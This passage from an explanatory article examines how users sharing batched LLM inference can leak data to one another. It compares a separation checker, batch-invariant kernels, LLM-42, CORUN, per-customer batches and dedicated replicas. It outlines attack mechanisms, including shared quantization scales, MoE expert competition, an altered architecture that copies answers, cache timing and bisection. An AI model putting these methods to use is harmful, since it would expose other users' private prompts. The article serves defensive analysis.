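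Later operations can't hide a leak, because combining values can only lower the lowest label or raise the highest. For the same reason, the checker can report a leak where none exists. If a model added Bob's value to Alice's and then subtracted it, exact arithmetic would leave Alice's result unchanged, but the checker would still report a leak. A clean result does prove that users' data doesn't mix.

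Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 collections on Hugging Face. It proved that 361 files keep users separate and found leaks in 269. All the leaks came from an operation that calculates one quantization scale for the whole batch, and Küchler and colleagues describe them as unintended and possibly hard to exploit. The checker reached neither result for the other 1,050 files. It can only reach a result if a file is valid, uses batching, has tables of fixed size and contains only operations for which the checker has a rule.

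On a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors and 128 gigabytes of memory, the check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models. The provider has to run it only once for each version of a model, so its cost is negligible compared with that of serving the model.

The proof has several limits:

- It applies to one batch size and one text length at a time. An attacker could plant operations that work only at other sizes, so the provider has to check every size it uses.
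- The checker reads only ONNX, a standard file format for models, and needs to know the size of every table in advance. It can't handle models that decide during a run which operations to perform. This may exclude many MoE models, because the number of tokens that each expert receives depends on the text.
- It assumes that the server assembles batches correctly, handles the KV cache without leaks and translates the model faithfully into code for the hardware. The faults that researchers found in vLLM and SGLang, such as reusing cached data from the wrong request, are outside its scope.
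- It doesn't consider response times, and it treats the number and length of requests as public.

The checker also ignores the order of additions. A dense model can pass even though its logits change slightly with the batch size.

### Fixing the order of additions

Batch-invariant kernels remove this last variation by adding numbers in the same order for every batch. In attention, for example, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four blocks of 250 when the server has spare cores, and into fewer blocks when the server is busy. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the block size. With blocks of 256, those 1,000 tokens are always divided into three full blocks and one of 232.

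The server also has to cut long prompts at the edges of these blocks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduces SGLang's deterministic mode, gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass. Normally the server would process the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. With blocks of 2,048 tokens, the last 144 of those 2,192 would split a block, so SGLang leaves them for the next pass.

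The main cost is speed, because a fixed order can't suit both small and large batches. On Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for 1,000 requests that normally took 26. LMSYS measured increases of 24% to 55% with the same model. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. vLLM's batch-invariant mode was slower still in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who developed the CORUN system, and in *BlockLock* (2026). The following table converts the results to the time needed for the same work:

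| Software | Model | Time compared with normal | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with early batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-8B | 1.6 times | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | Qwen3-8B on an H200 GPU | 1.2 to 1.6 times | LMSYS |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | Llama-3.1-8B on H100 GPUs | 1.3 to 1.6 times | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | More than 2 times | *BlockLock* |
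| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | Up to 3.8 times | Zhao and colleagues |

A service that normally needs 100 GPUs would therefore need between about 120 and 380 to handle the same load.

The guarantee may also be incomplete. LMSYS ran each of its tests 50 times and always got a single output in deterministic mode, compared with up to 18 different outputs in normal mode. But it compared only the texts, and identical texts can have slightly different logits. *Vosti* (2026), which presents another deterministic server, reports mismatched logits in both SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes. Its tests varied the batch size as well as how the server split prompts and reused cached text, so other users' requests may not have caused the mismatches.

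vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation of its mode, describes the feature as a beta version that operators have to switch on. It recommends the mode for debugging, reinforcement learning and testing, and LMSYS likewise recommends SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Neither presents it as a way to protect users from one another.

### Verifying tokens or padding the batch

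Gond and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown by generating tokens with ordinary kernels and checking them afterwards. Their system, LLM-42, recalculates a group of recent tokens in a pass of fixed size, in which the kernels always use the same order of addition. Suppose the ordinary kernels produce "eggs and milk", but the check gives "eggs or". The server keeps "eggs", takes "or" from the check, discards "milk" and continues from there. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check.

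Checking adds little overhead because the server can process many known tokens in parallel, and few of them fail the check. With Llama-3.1-8B on H100 GPUs, the server had to recompute less than 3% of tokens in seven of eight sets of 4,096 requests, and at most 11% in the other. Even when every request needed repeatable output, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight sets and 6% slower in the other.

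LLM-42's biggest advantage is that customers can choose repeatable output for individual requests. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, the server normally produced 931 tokens a second. When one request needed repeatable output, throughput fell to 911 with LLM-42 and to 415 with SGLang's deterministic mode, which had to use slower kernels for the whole batch.

This choice does little to stop an attacker who wants to read another user's text. The attacker looks for changes in their own logits, so they would leave the setting off. To remove this variation, a provider would have to check every request. A victim could use the setting to protect their own answer from changes due to rounding, but those changes are hard for an attacker to control anyway.

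CORUN instead gives every pass a predictable size. The server processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of a fixed size, 256 places in the tests, and fills unused places with padding. Most ordinary kernels then give a token the same result wherever it is in the batch, so CORUN can keep using them.

On Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, this gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In a check of 32 prompts per model, each prompt produced identical tokens and logprobs whether it ran alone or in a batch of 32, though each answer had at most eight tokens.

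CORUN suits large jobs better than a chat service. When 256 requests arrived at once, the server spent 30 seconds processing prompts before continuing any of the answers. Padding is also wasteful when few people are using the service. With a single active request, CORUN was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

The two groups disagree about LLM-42. Zhao and colleagues found that it was slower than batch-invariant vLLM when every request needed checking. They also had to discard 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model. They suggest that a tiny difference in an MoE model's router can change which experts process a token, and that this has a larger effect than a rounding error. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on a dense model, so their results may be too optimistic for the MoE models that many providers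 run.

*BlockLock* also fixes the dimensions of the batch and reports 5.4% to 6.9% more latency than ordinary vLLM. However, those tests used batches of four, so they are weak evidence of the overhead on a busy server.

### Would identical outputs keep prompts secret?

An attacker could learn nothing about the other requests in a batch from logits that stayed exactly the same whatever those requests contained. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee that an operation gives the same result for the same input values, but another user's request can change those values before the operation starts, so the logits can still vary.

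In the earlier example of a shared scale, the attacker's value of 0.27 became 0.282 beside one victim and 0.251 beside another. If the next step multiplies it by 2, a batch-invariant kernel reliably returns 0.564 in the first case and 0.502 in the second, so the leak remains even though the kernel has worked correctly. Similarly, if the attacker's tokens have filled an expert, the kernel can't restore the contribution that the victim's token has lost.

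vLLM promises outputs that don't depend on "the batch size or the order of requests in a batch". This says nothing about the contents of the other requests, and the documentation's list of changes doesn't mention quantization scales or expert capacity. Zhao and colleagues prove that CORUN's outputs are repeatable, but their proof assumes that no request's values enter another's calculation. It therefore can't show that users are separate.

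CORUN would still stop the attacks on experts in the form researchers have tested. Those attacks target the victim's prompt, and CORUN processes each prompt alone, so no other users' tokens compete with it. The quantization attack targets the answer, which CORUN generates in a shared batch. LLM-42 also processes prompts separately, but it generates and checks answers from several users together. If those answers shared a quantization scale, the check would depend on other users' text.

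Batch-invariant kernels, which make the arithmetic repeatable, could even help the attacker. They would remove the rounding noise that can hide a correct guess in the quantization attack, but not the effect of the shared scale. Bisection would probably also become easier, because the logits would no longer change between queries.

Conversely, a server can keep users separate without giving repeatable outputs. If a company has a server to itself, the logits may change slightly with the number of its own requests, but the logits contain no information about other companies.

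### Separate batches and separate machines

The provider could put only one customer's requests in each batch, but the smaller batches could reduce the server's total throughput. In measurements by Gond and colleagues, a server using ordinary kernels produced 845 tokens a second for 10 requests and 931 for 11. Each request got about 85 tokens a second in both cases, so the extra request did not slow the others.

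If the 11th request belongs to a different customer, it needs its own pass. If that pass takes as long as the pass for the other ten, the server takes twice as long to produce 11 tokens, so total throughput halves to about 465 tokens a second. If all 11 requests belong to different customers, throughput falls by 91%, to about 85 tokens a second. In practice the loss would be slightly smaller, because a pass with one request is a little faster. A large customer who can fill a batch alone would lose much less.

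Separating users also has little effect on performance when the service is quiet, because a replica running fewer than two requests has nothing to separate. Tan and colleagues measured a median load of 0.76 running requests per replica. If requests arrive independently, a replica would be running two or more only about 18% of the time at that load, and about 50% of the time in the busiest period.

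A dedicated replica separates customers further, because they also don't share memory, queues or a cache on that machine. But the customer pays for it even when it is idle. If it is in use 10% of the time, the customer pays for ten hours of hardware for each hour of use.

Random placement is cheaper but doesn't guarantee separation, because strangers still share batches. It can also prevent the server from reusing cached text. On the platform Tan and colleagues studied, 77.7% of input tokens came from the cache, so losing all of that reuse would mean processing about 4.5 times as many input tokens. A provider could reduce this extra processing by choosing a replica at random for each conversation and sending later messages to the same replica.

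The following table shows which leaks between customers each measure should stop. The entries are inferred from how the measures work, because Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested for repeatable outputs, not for resistance to an attacker.

| Leak or attack | Batch-invariant kernels | CORUN | One customer per batch | Dedicated replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding that depends on batch size | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
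| Competition for experts during prefill | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Shared scale while generating answers | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Altered architecture that copies answers within a batch | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Response times that reveal cached text | Not stopped | Not stopped | Only if the cache is separate too | Stopped if the cache is on the replica |
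| Delays from filling the server's memory | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |

None of these measures automatically separates people who share an application, such as the patients using a hospital's chatbot. To separate them, the hospital would have to tell the provider which patient sent each message, and the provider would have to batch the messages by patient. Few patients send enough messages at once to fill a batch, so throughput would fall almost as much as in the worst case above.
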